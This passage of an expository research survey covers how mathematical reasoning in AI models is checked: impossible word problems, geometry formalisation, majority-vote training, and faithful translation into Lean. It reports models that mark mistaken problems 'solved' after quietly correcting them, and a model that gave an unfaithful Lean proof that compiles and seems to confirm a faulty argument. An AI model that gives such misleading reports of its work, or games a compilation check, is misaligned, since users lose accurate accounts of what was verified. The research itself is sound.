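A perfect reasoner would score 100 in the first column and 0 in the second. Claude Opus 4.6 looks flawless in the first, but in nearly a fifth of its answers in the second it guards against an obstacle that is no longer there. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed. Models still missed some conditions of the car-wash type, where an object has to be at the destination. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the ten models chose to drive only 46 per cent of the time on average. General instructions, such as telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first, clearly improved a model's ability to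 tell the two versions apart in only one of twelve combinations of prompt and model.

Models seem to do worse when a question contains numbers. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that each describe an impossible task, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and include figures to calculate with. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the twelve models tested, identified the impossibility and refused the task in only 54.8 per cent of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5 per cent. The more figures a request contained, the worse the models did. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers kept rewriting the items until a strong model failed on them.

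Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. When they asked four models about the same facts without the surrounding task, the models answered correctly in over 90 per cent of the failed cases retested. However, they retested only cases in which the model had already recognised the problem and complied anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 also carried out 31 per cent of the tasks without objecting, and the retest does not show what it knew in those cases. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that models identify a faulty question when asked to judge it but answer it when asked to solve it. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) targets that gap directly by training models on questions that lack a premise.

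The strongest evidence on current models comes from engineering. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one problem was sound and the other had a changed value or assumption that made the situation impossible, such as a load on a beam that would already have collapsed. The models got no warning of this in the prompt and had to end each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve".

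GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each rejected all 30 impossible versions. Three other recent Claude models failed to reject 12 of 90. In 11 of those 12, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected problem and still reported "solved". In five of the 11, the correction appeared only in the prose. A training program that reads only the status or the final number would treat such a reply as if the model had missed the flaw.

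Models' ability to solve problems was only weakly related to their ability to notice impossible ones. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 separate problems from the same five families and rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected 7. Rewarding correct solutions may therefore improve solving more than it improves noticing impossible problems.

On this evidence, the claim that models do not make sense of word problems is too strong for the best models of late 2026. They notice many faults, including some that take expert knowledge to see. But careful calculation can reveal the contradiction in a mechanics problem, whereas in the problem about Steve's planks, calculating 4 × 2.5 correctly does not reveal that cut pieces of wood do not rejoin. All these experiments also tested finished models, so they show which errors a model has when label-free training starts,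 but not how the training affects those errors.

### Common sense as code

Python can solve the planks problem, and the correct program differs from the wrong one only in that it rounds before multiplying instead of after. For the rope problem, a program can easily subtract a length for every knot, but someone has to estimate that length. Nine pieces make 13.5 metres and need eight knots, so they are enough if each knot uses less than about 19 centimetres and the man needs no extra rope at the poles.

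Davis (2023), in *Mathematics, word problems, common sense, and artificial intelligence*, explains that people leave such things out because the everyday knowledge in a simple problem is often so obvious that nobody notices using it. In one of his examples, someone pours 200 cubic centimetres of water into a cylinder 8 centimetres across and then sets a 4-centimetre cube of rock on the bottom. To work out how high the water stands, the solver has to know that rock keeps its shape, that water keeps its volume, and that the two cannot occupy the same space.

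A program can express all of this by adding the two volumes and dividing by the area of the base, which gives about 5.3 centimetres. This is correct only because the water covers the rock. With 100 cubic centimetres of water, the top of the rock would stick out and the true height would be 2.9 centimetres, but the same program would print 3.3. The programmer can fix this by adding a second case to the code, but has to think of that case first. The program's answer to the original question is right either way, so checking that answer would not reveal the missing case.

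Formal statements leave things out in the same way. Davis reprints a problem in which Annie and Barbara meet at the closest point equidistant from them and then walk 5 units up to Charlie. OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, translated it into the language of Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean. The translation omits the meeting point and states that Annie's and Barbara's distances from Charlie add up to 5, when they actually add up to about 34. The researchers who ran the experiment had marked this translation as correct. Because the statement is false, Isabelle could not prove it, and a formal check would have rejected the right answer, 5.

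Could a program leave a gap where the common sense belongs and let the model fill it? Weir, Khalifa and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Reason via Program Generation, Emulation, and Search*, tried this with a method called CoGEX. They trained two Llama 2 models to write Python programs in which some functions have a name but no code, and then to write out what the program would return. No Python interpreter took part. In that style, Steve's problem might look like this:

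```
def pieces(material, count, size):
    if can_merge(material):
        return int(count * size)
    return count * int(size)
```

`can_merge` is undefined, so Python would stop there with an error. A CoGEX model instead uses what it has learned to fill in "no" for wood or "yes" for water, and continues.

With the larger Llama 2 model, which has 13 billion parameters, the gains were biggest where the program itself did the calculation. Compared with the better of two ordinary methods, accuracy rose from 44.5 to 63.9 per cent on adding large numbers and from 46.0 to 50.3 on SVAMP. It rose less on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge (63.4 to 64.0), and on Social IQa, which concerns social situations (63.4 to 65.5). The smaller model gained about five points on each of those last two tests, so the format could help with common sense too. But giving up the interpreter lowered accuracy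 on the additions, since Python would have got every one of them right.

These models are weak by today's standards, and a current one would fill in `can_merge` far more reliably. But if a training system ran the program in Python and called the model for the missing function, Python would still check only the arithmetic. It would confirm that 4 × 2 is 8 or that 4 × 2.5 is 10, depending on the model's answer about wood.

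## Geometry problems that depend on a diagram

Points A, B and C lie on a line. AB is 5 centimetres long and BC is 3. How long is AC? If B lies between the other two points, AC is 8 centimetres. If C lies between A and B, it is 2. A textbook would print a figure next to the question, and one look would settle the matter. Python calculates either answer:

```
AB = 5
BC = 3
print(AB + BC)
print(AB - BC)
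```

In the problem about Steve's planks, the missing fact was common knowledge. Here it is on the page, but in the picture, and whoever writes the program has to see it there. Figures mostly supply facts about position:

| The figure shows | Wording that leaves it open | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Order of points on a line | "D lies on BC" | Between B and C, at an end, or beyond |
| Side of a line | "An equilateral triangle on AB" | Above AB or below it |
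| Whether two curves meet | "Let C be where the circles cross" | They cross, or they do not |
| Which angle | "The angle between the lines" | 50° or 130° |

*MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the different readings of "D lies on BC" become different Lean statements. All of them may compile, and more than one may be provable.

### What Euclid took from the figure

In the first proposition of the *Elements*, Euclid constructs an equilateral triangle on a given segment ab. He draws a circle centered at a that passes through b, and another centered at b that passes through a. He takes c to be a point where the circles cross. Since b and c both lie on the first circle, ac is as long as ab. Since a and c both lie on the second, bc is as long as ab too, so all three sides are equal.

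Euclid never proves that the circles cross. The crossing is visible in the figure, but it does not follow from the definition of a circle. If a is at (0, 0) and b is at (1, 0), the circles cross at (1/2, √3/2), and √3 is irrational. In a plane containing only points with rational coordinates, the two circles would pass through each other without sharing a point. A formal proof therefore needs a rule that guarantees the crossing.

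Avigad, Dean and Mumma (2008), in *A formal system for Euclid's Elements*, worked out such rules. They build on an observation by the philosopher Ken Manders that Euclid takes from the figure only facts that survive slightly inaccurate drawing, such as the order of points or the crossing of two lines. Equal lengths would not survive it, and Euclid always justifies those in the text. The formal system, called E, treats the first kind as diagrammatic assertions and the second as metric assertions. It handles the first proposition as follows:

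1. Given two distinct points a and b, a construction rule permits a circle α with centre a through b, and a circle β with centre b through a.
2. The centre of a circle lies inside it. So a is inside α and on β, while b is on α and inside β.
3. An intersection rule covers exactly this arrangement and concludes that α and β cross.
4. A construction rule permits a point c where they cross.
5. A transfer rule turns facts about position into facts about length. Points on the same circle are equally far from its centre, so ac = ab and bc = ab.

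This proof contains no drawing. E replaces the figure with a list of the facts that the construction guarantees and whatever follows directly from them, which is stricter than reading facts off a drawing. Suppose c and d lie on opposite sides of the line through a and b, and the line cd crosses that line at e. Then e must lie between c and d, but it may or may not lie between a and b, even though any particular drawing will show one or the other. E allows only the conclusion about c and d, while a model that takes its facts from a single image could easily draw both.

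E closely reproduces most of the reasoning in the first four books of the *Elements*, but it sometimes requires steps that Euclid left out. For example, when Euclid bisects an angle, he assumes from the figure that a new point falls inside the angle. A proof in E has to rule out the other positions.

### Translating Euclid into Lean

In *Autoformalizing Euclidean Geometry*, Murphy, Yang and colleagues (2024) put a version of the formal system E into Lean and added a solver to prove the steps Euclid took from the diagram. For example, when a proof picks a point where two circles cross, the writer names the circles and the solver tries to prove that they cross. The researchers used this system to formalise all 48 propositions of Book I by hand, staying close to Euclid's text. Lean cannot fully verify the solver's results, so those steps depend on the solver being correct.

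The researchers then tested whether a model could do the translation. Their benchmark, LeanEuclid, combines the 48 propositions with 125 school problems. In January 2024, with five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 translated 18.9 per cent of the theorem statements correctly, and GPT-4V, which also received the figures, translated 21.0 per cent correctly. For whole proofs, the rates were 18.8 per cent for GPT-4 and 23.1 per cent for GPT-4V.

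Current models would surely do better, but the text of the benchmark's school problems left out facts that only the figure showed. The researchers added those facts to the text by hand, so the test mostly measured translation after a person had already read the figure.

Murphy and colleagues scored a translation by having a solver try to prove it equivalent to a correct reference version. In a check of 86 translations, the solver accepted 16, all correct, and wrongly rejected three. This method is good for grading a benchmark, but label-free training has no reference version to compare with.

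### How AlphaGeometry solves a problem

The best-known geometry systems use much narrower languages than Lean. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry and its successor. A simple example of a geometry problem is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle with AB = AC.

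1. **Translate.** The conditions become `triangle a b c; a b = a c`, and the goal becomes `eqangle b a b c c b c a`, meaning that the angle between lines BA and BC equals the angle between CB and CA. The original language had nine such relations, among them equal lengths, perpendicular lines and four points on one circle.
2. **Draw.** Software computes coordinates for points that meet the conditions.
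3. **Deduce.** An engine applies a fixed set of rules to the known facts, adds the results to the list, and repeats until nothing new follows.
4. **Add a point.** If the goal is not on the list, a language model proposes an auxiliary point, such as a midpoint, and the engine runs again. As *AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains, pure deduction cannot introduce new objects.
5. **Stop** when the goal appears on the list or the time runs out.

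Proposing a bad point wastes time but cannot make a false proof pass, because the engine still has to derive every step. On 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the first AlphaGeometry solved 14 by deduction alone and 25 with proposed points.

AlphaGeometry2 and the geometry engine in *Aristotle* (2025) take facts about position from a drawing that software computes from the formal input. AlphaGeometry2 uses the drawing to check whether two points are distinct, or whether the vertices of two triangles run in the same direction, clockwise or counterclockwise. Aristotle's engine uses its drawing earlier, selecting the rules that hold numerically before it starts deducing. If the translation into formal language leaves the order of points A, B and C open, the drawing will still show some order, which may not be the one in the textbook.

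### What the languages can express

The first AlphaGeometry language could express 66 per cent of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. AlphaGeometry2 added problems whose answer is an angle or a ratio, linear equations between lengths or angles, and moving points. This raised coverage to 88 per cent. The rest involve solid geometry, inequalities, non-linear equations, or an arbitrary number of points.

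The formal language had become a bigger obstacle than proof search. Chervonyi and colleagues divided the problems into 50 tasks, and AlphaGeometry2 solved 42, slightly more than an average gold medallist. It could not express six of the other eight, and it tried and failed to solve the remaining two. InternGeometry, the system in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025), later solved 44 of the 50. Most of the six it missed again required computations that its engine's language could not express.

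A language can also be too coarse for problems it does cover. Many olympiad systems measure the angle between whole lines, called a full angle. Suppose a chord AB subtends an angle of 50° at every point on one arc of a circle. It subtends 130° at points on the other arc, but the full angle is the same on both. This is convenient in a proof because one statement covers both cases, but a problem that asks for the size of the angle requires telling them apart. *Euclid-Omni* (Li, Bi and colleagues, 2026) therefore bases its engine, Euclidea, on the system of Avigad and colleagues, which records which side of a line a point lies on.

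Researchers keep extending these languages. *Hilbert-Geo* (2026) has one for solid geometry, but it guarantees a correct solution only if the problem has been parsed accurately. Lean can already state inequalities and problems about any number of points. By 2026, then, stating a problem correctly in a formal language had replaced the lack of a suitable language as the main difficulty.

### Proofs of the wrong theorem

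Google DeepMind (2024) reported that people translated the 2024 olympiad problems into formal language by hand before the systems started. A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) announced an officially graded gold-medal result for a model that worked in ordinary language. Shen and colleagues kept the formal proof and automated the translation. In their system, a language model writes the problem in a simple geometric notation, a fixed program converts that into Lean, and a second model looks for a proof or a counterexample, which Lean then checks.

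On 43 past IMO problems, the system proved 29 of its own Lean translations and refuted the other 14. The original theorems are true, so those 14 translations had to be wrong. Typically they lacked a condition that any figure would show. In a problem from 2007, the translation allowed a "parallelogram" whose corners all lie on one line, for which the conclusion is false. After experts repaired the 14 statements, the system proved them all. It also translated and proved a geometry problem from the 2026 olympiad without any repair.

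The researchers also had three experts judge 200 translations, including those 43, by majority vote. The table compares their verdicts with the prover's later results.

| Experts' verdict | Proved | Refuted | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 128 | 22 | 7 |
| Not faithful | 17 | 23 | 3 |

The experts approved 22 statements that turned out to be false. Shen and colleagues suggest this happened because people read a formal statement with the intended figure in mind and overlook the odd shapes it also allows.

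The 17 proofs in the lower row are more worrying for label-free training, because Lean confirmed them but the experts judged that they prove something other than the original problem. Rewarding any proof that compiles would have rewarded all 145 proofs, about 12 per cent of them for the wrong theorem. The refutations are less worrying because, if a training set contains only true theorems, a counterexample exposes a bad translation without an answer key or an expert. However, it cannot expose a mistranslation that is itself a true statement, and in these experiments people still had to make the repairs.

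### When the model misreads the figure

Olympiad problems are a poor test of reading figures because they normally state everything in words and leave the drawing to the contestant. Chervonyi and colleagues gave one version of their language model the diagram as an image, but this did not increase the number of problems the model solved on its own. School problems, by contrast, often show a length or a right angle only in the figure, and a model that misses it will give the solver a well-formed description of a different figure.

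Results on Geometry3K, a set of school-level calculation problems with figures, suggest how much depends on this step. Euclidea solved 595 of 601 problems when given formal descriptions that people had annotated and corrected. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model that worked from the image and the text, got 56.4 per cent right. The gap reflects both misread figures and faulty reasoning, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a small model from early 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. It does show that very little of the difficulty lies in the formal part.

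*MathVerse* (2024) more directly separates reading a diagram from reasoning about it. It presents each problem in six versions, which move information from the text into the figure until the whole question is an image. A model that reads figures well should score about the same on all six. Most models at the time struggled to understand the diagrams, and some did better without an image.

### Voting on a misread figure

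Drawing more samples helps less with a misread figure than with an arithmetic error. A typical vision-language model converts the image into numbers before it generates any text, and this conversion is deterministic, so every sampled solution starts from the same numbers. If the conversion loses the order of B and C, more sampling can't recover it. A program written by the same model also starts from those numbers, so agreement between the program and a written solution doesn't rule out a shared misreading.

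Suppose the figure for the opening question shows C between A and B, so that the right answer is 2. In eight of ten sampled solutions, the model misreads the figure and answers 8. As with Olivia's bagels, a majority-vote reward favours the wrong answer. If the model had misread the figure in all ten, the question would have no effect on the update. The damage comes from figures that the model usually misreads but sometimes gets right, because training then makes the correct reading less likely.

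Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Post-Training for Multi-Modal LLM Reasoning via GRPO*, tested majority-vote training on problems with images. To explain why it should work, they calculate that if each of ten solutions to a two-way question is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others, the majority is right about 85 per cent of the time. Independence is a strong assumption here. If the model read 70 per cent of figures correctly and all ten solutions shared the same reading, the vote would be right 70 per cent of the time, no better than a single solution.

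MM-UPT hides the answers of an existing dataset and trains on the vote. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four benchmarks after training on two geometry datasets with either the vote or the answer key. The last row uses ThinkLite-11K, which contains only questions that the model rarely gets right.

| Training | MathVision | MathVerse | MathVista | We-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
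| None | 24.9 | 43.8 | 66.3 | 62.9 |
| Geometry3K, vote | 27.3 | 42.5 | 68.5 | 66.6 |
| Geometry3K, key | 28.3 | 46.4 | 69.3 | 68.9 |
| GeoQA, vote | 27.1 | 43.7 | 68.9 | 68.2 |
| GeoQA, key | 26.2 | 46.3 | 67.5 | 66.7 |
| ThinkLite-11K, vote | 21.1 | 37.1 | 59.2 | 59.0 |

Voting on geometry problems clearly helped on three of the benchmarks, and with GeoQA it beat the answer key. But on MathVerse, the key raised accuracy by about 2.5 points with either dataset, while voting lowered it slightly. This pattern would be expected if voting improves reasoning but cannot correct misread figures, because MathVerse is designed to test whether models see the diagram.

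This evidence is weak, though, because the drops are small and two of the three other models that Wei and colleagues trained on Geometry3K with the vote improved slightly on MathVerse. The losses after training on ThinkLite-11K are much larger and affect every benchmark. Wei and colleagues attribute them to votes that amplify wrong answers, but the experiment does not show how many of those answers came from misreading a figure.

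Li and colleagues avoid the translation step by working in the opposite direction. Their software generates a formal problem, Euclidea solves it, and the software then draws the figure and writes the text. The formal version must match the figure, because the figure was made from it. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 10,000 of these problems with their solutions, plus 10,000 from an existing collection. Its accuracy rose from 56.4 to 61.0 per cent on Geometry3K, and from 44.1 to 51.0 per cent on a version of MathVerse that puts more of the information in the figure.

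This is ordinary training on worked solutions, not label-free training, although nobody had to write the solutions for the generated half. That half covers only figures that the software can draw. The researchers added the existing problems because test images can include buildings, trees and tables, which their generator doesn't produce.

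## Proofs written in ordinary mathematical language

A check on a proof can establish that the theorem is true, that a particular written argument for it is valid, or that a person can learn from the argument why the theorem holds. A careful reader of a good textbook proof gets all three, but a computer check can establish one without the others.

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) uses a small example, the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true because the cubic factors as (x − 1)²(x + 1), and neither factor is negative for those values of x. The paper's example of a faulty proof instead uses the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)² and the claim that both factors are nonnegative. The factorization is wrong because at x = 0 the cubic equals 1 but the product equals −1. The claim about the factors is also wrong,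 because x − 1 is negative for every x below 1.

Suppose a training task is to find the cubic's smallest value on that range. Both arguments lead to the correct answer, 0, so an answer key or a majority vote would reward both. A Python program that tried thousands of values of x would also confirm the 0 without testing either argument. If the task is instead to prove a given statement, there is no answer to compare. Every solution ends with that statement, so a majority-vote reward would give them all a 1, and the model would learn nothing from the question.

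*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) examined how often language models give right answers with bad arguments. Human judges graded more than 5,000 proofs written by the models. When they graded the whole proof and not just the final answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by about 8 per cent and o3's by nearly 30 per cent. Both models are old now, but the difference between them suggests that final answers are unreliable even for judging which model argues better.

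### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Lean checks every step, so if a proof compiles and its formal statement matches the intended theorem, the theorem is true. This doesn't mean that anyone understands the proof, as the case of the Riemann hypothesis showed in November 2026.

The Riemann Hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on has real part 1/2. The zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no human-readable paper. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

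A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They worked through four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published earlier that month in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026).

| Question | What the communities reported |
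|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the theorem in words? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two programs found the proved theorem identical to Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean? | Lean's own checker and several independent ones accepted it |

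Software answered the last three questions. The third is necessary because Lean's notation is very flexible. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that someone can redefine the natural numbers and then prove a statement that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

The fourth question guards against faults in the kernel, the part of Lean that ultimately accepts or rejects every proof. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) reports that in July 2026 both the kernel and a second checker accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. Lean's creator, de Moura, has since announced new checkers in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), including one with a formal proof of its own consistency. Breitner, who created that checker, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a Lean bug without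 being asked to.

The first question needs people. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists human error in the formal statement among the risks that remain even after the strictest check Lean offers. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case, because Mathlib already contained a statement of it and that statement is short. Slightly simplified, it reads:

```
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
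```

In words, if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib assigns it a conventional value there, and the statement excludes that point. To see that the line is right, a reader has to know the number theory and the convention, and trust Mathlib's definition of `riemannZeta`.

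Buzzard gives an example of an incorrect Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem: `∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the statement fails when a, b and c are all 0. The error does little damage because nobody can prove a false statement. If the writer had excluded zero but fixed n at 4, Lean would have accepted a proof of only a special case, which Fermat himself settled.

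Longer statements are much harder to vet. In 2026 the company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions, and thinks the best evidence for the statement's correctness is that Axiom's system proved it. His view is reasonable, since many mistakes in the definitions would have made the theorem false. But as with the geometry translations, a mistake that left the statement true but weaker than intended would go unnoticed.

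Sometimes the Lean code accompanying a paper does not state the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers with results from its models. Buzzard counts 290 with Lean code, and in about 38 of those the code never states the main theorem. One paper sets out to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a training reward that depended only on whether the accompanying code compiles would count all of these papers as verified.

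Even a complete and faithful formal proof may teach a reader very little. According to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and does not claim to know a result before studying its proof.

That study has begun for the Riemann hypothesis. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page draft guide, reduces the proof's main inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) followed on 2 December with a short derivation that leaves out one essential arithmetic bound.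 People clearly value the shorter versions more, but a reward based on whether Lean accepts a proof would be the same for 76,000 lines as for 17 million.

### How a wrong proof becomes a correct one

Alpöge's proof had no written version for the Lean code to contradict. When formalisation starts from a written proof, the two can differ. Bastounis and colleagues gave their faulty proof about the cubic to GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model found the right factors and returned a correct proof. Such a proof can be short:

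```
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have e : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [e]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The second line states the factorisation, and the command `ring` checks it by algebra. The last line uses the facts that a square is never negative and that x + 1 is not negative here. A faithful translation of the faulty proof would have had `(x - 1) * (x + 1)^2` in the second line, so `ring` would have failed and the user would have discovered the mistake. Instead, the user has a wrong proof and a Lean file that appears to confirm it.

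The model also changed a correct proof. The theorem was that the trace of A², the sum of its diagonal entries, is never negative when A is a real symmetric matrix. The written proof first diagonalized A. The Lean proof skipped that step and showed that the trace of A² is the sum of the squares of all of A's entries. Both proofs are valid, but Lean did not check the written one.

Bastounis and colleagues attribute these changes to how the system tests for success. The system holds the formal statement fixed, writes a Lean proof using the text as a guide, and revises it until Lean accepts it. Any valid proof ends the process, even one that departs from the text. If the written argument is wrong, only an unfaithful translation of it can compile. Training a model with compilation as the reward would presumably make unfaithful translations more common, although their examples come from a finished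 chatbot, not a training run.

The same mismatch appears in research mathematics. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The proof shows that a smooth flow driven by an outside force can stop being smooth ("blow up") after a finite time. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean formalisation, and Bastounis and colleagues compared the two.

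One step in the paper solves the equation Nφ = F, where F is a known smooth function on a torus (a square whose opposite edges are joined) and N takes the derivative in a fixed direction. The paper bounds the solution φ and its derivatives up to order m using the derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs the derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

The two proofs differ by one derivative because they handle an infinite sum differently. Both write F as a sum of waves with different frequencies k. Solving for φ can enlarge a wave by a factor of about |k|, which uses up one of the extra derivatives, so the paper's four leave terms that shrink like 1/|k|³. In two dimensions the sum is finite if the terms shrink like a power of 1/|k| higher than 2, so four derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses terms that shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which requires a fifth derivative. Its bound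 is weaker because it depends on one more derivative of F.

By this count the paper's bound looks right, but Bastounis and colleagues point out that Lean has not checked it. They do not claim that OpenAI's written proof contains an error. They found a second mismatch in an estimate involving the fluid's pressure, where the Lean proof uses a different bound and a different method.

The theorem holds, because Lean checked a complete proof that needs only the weaker bounds. The written argument still needs a separate check, by referees or by some other means. A mathematician who uses the paper's four-derivative bound elsewhere is relying on a step that Lean never confirmed. Bastounis and colleagues add that future models will train on mathematical papers, so an error that a compiled Lean file seems to rule out could enter the training data.

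### How hard is faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can always translate mathematics faithfully. In their example, a textbook takes a polynomial p with integer coefficients and defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to xₖ. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the statement makes sense only if such an n exists.

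If p = x₁ + x₂ + 1 − n, the equation has no solution for n = 0, so n is 0 and r is 1. If p = x₁ + x₂ − n, then x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is a solution for every n, so no n fits the definition and r is undefined. Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation therefore gives r = 1 for both polynomials, and both versions compile.

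No program can tell such cases apart for every polynomial, and the halting problem helps explain why. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every given program, whether it will ever stop. A machine that could do this would be able to decide whether the equation has a solution for n = 0, because a search for a solution is a program that stops when it finds one. It could then do the same for n = 1, n = 2 and so on. It would eventually reach a suitable n if one exists, but would otherwise run forever without establishing that there is none.

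Bastounis and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this once the equation can have nine or more unknowns x. They also construct an endless series of ever harder versions by adding more layers of "for some number" and "for every number" to the definition. This is the basis for their claim that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem".

The theorem rules out a single procedure that always gives an answer and is right for every polynomial. It does not show that hard cases are common in ordinary mathematics. Programmers often prove that a particular program stops, despite the halting problem, and Lean normally requires such a proof before it accepts a recursive function. A translation system could require a proof that n exists before it accepts the definition. It would have to leave some cases undecided, but it would never accept a definition that relies on an empty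 set. Human translators have no general method for these polynomials either, so the difficulty lies more in the mathematics than in the translation.

Bastounis and colleagues say that current guess-and-check methods are "doomed to mistranslate". This is true of systems that must give a verdict on every case, but not necessarily of systems that can decline. In practice, though, rewarding a model for translations that compile gives it no reason to decline.

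The record of existing systems is a better reason for doubt. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists among the milestones of 2026 a project in which Meta researchers formalised large parts of 26 mathematics textbooks. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who were much less impressed. The project reported formalising 56 per cent of one book's target statements, but a reader who went through them could not find one without a fatal error. The project had relied mainly on other models to check that its translations were faithful.

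*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models translate mathematical texts into Lean. Four experts compared 460 texts with their Lean versions phrase by phrase and found errors in 296. In one example, the textbook's theorem covers spaces over the real or the complex numbers, but the Lean version covers only the complex ones. An earlier benchmark built by experts had accepted that version as correct.

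GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the eight models on finding errors, a test that requires locating each faulty phrase and not just detecting that something is wrong. It found every error in 34.3 per cent of the faulty translations, but in only 4.5 per cent of those with two or more errors. Models also rarely identified cases where they lacked information. When the researchers withheld the surrounding text, 85 translations could be right or wrong depending on the reading, and the best model labelled only 28.2 per cent of these as undecidable.

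### Questions that ask for an answer

Lean can prove only statements, but many exercises ask the solver to find something. "Find the smallest positive number divisible by both 4 and 6" is neither true nor false. In *SAGE*, Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026) describe three ways to turn such a question into a statement, each with a drawback. In the table, `S` is the set of positive numbers divisible by both 4 and 6, and `sorry` marks a missing piece in Lean.

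| Formal version | Drawback |
|---|---|
| `IsLeast S 12` | Someone has to know the answer first |
| `def x : ℕ := sorry`, then `IsLeast S x` | The prover has to edit the problem to fill in `x` |
| `∃ x, IsLeast S x` | A proof need not reveal the answer |

The third version only requires a proof that a smallest number exists. The set contains 24, and every non-empty set of natural numbers has a smallest member, so Lean would accept a proof in which 12 never appears.

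When models translate a question into Lean, they often guess the answer and include it in the formal statement. Hirtz and colleagues tested translation on 300 competition-style questions, nearly all of which asked for an answer. When a model translated a question in one pass, 70.9 per cent of the results contained an answer that the model had not been given. Their own system, Sage, cut the rate to 2.7 per cent. It translates in four stages and revises the result with feedback from Lean and from a model that compares the meaning with the original.

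Within four attempts, Sage produced a translation that compiled and passed a faithfulness check on 73.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 42.0 per cent for a model trained specifically to translate into Lean. However, a language model judged faithfulness, and the results from Feng and colleagues suggest that such a judge misses many errors.

Putting an answer into the statement could help label-free training. A training system could insert the final answer from each sampled solution and use a prover to try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. `IsLeast S 24` is false and `IsLeast S 12` has a proof, so the system could reward the right answer without an answer key. This would still require a faithful translation of the rest of the question and a prover strong enough to find the proof. A guessed answer does harm when the system treats the statement as a translation of the question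 even though nobody has confirmed the guess.

### Models that grade written proofs

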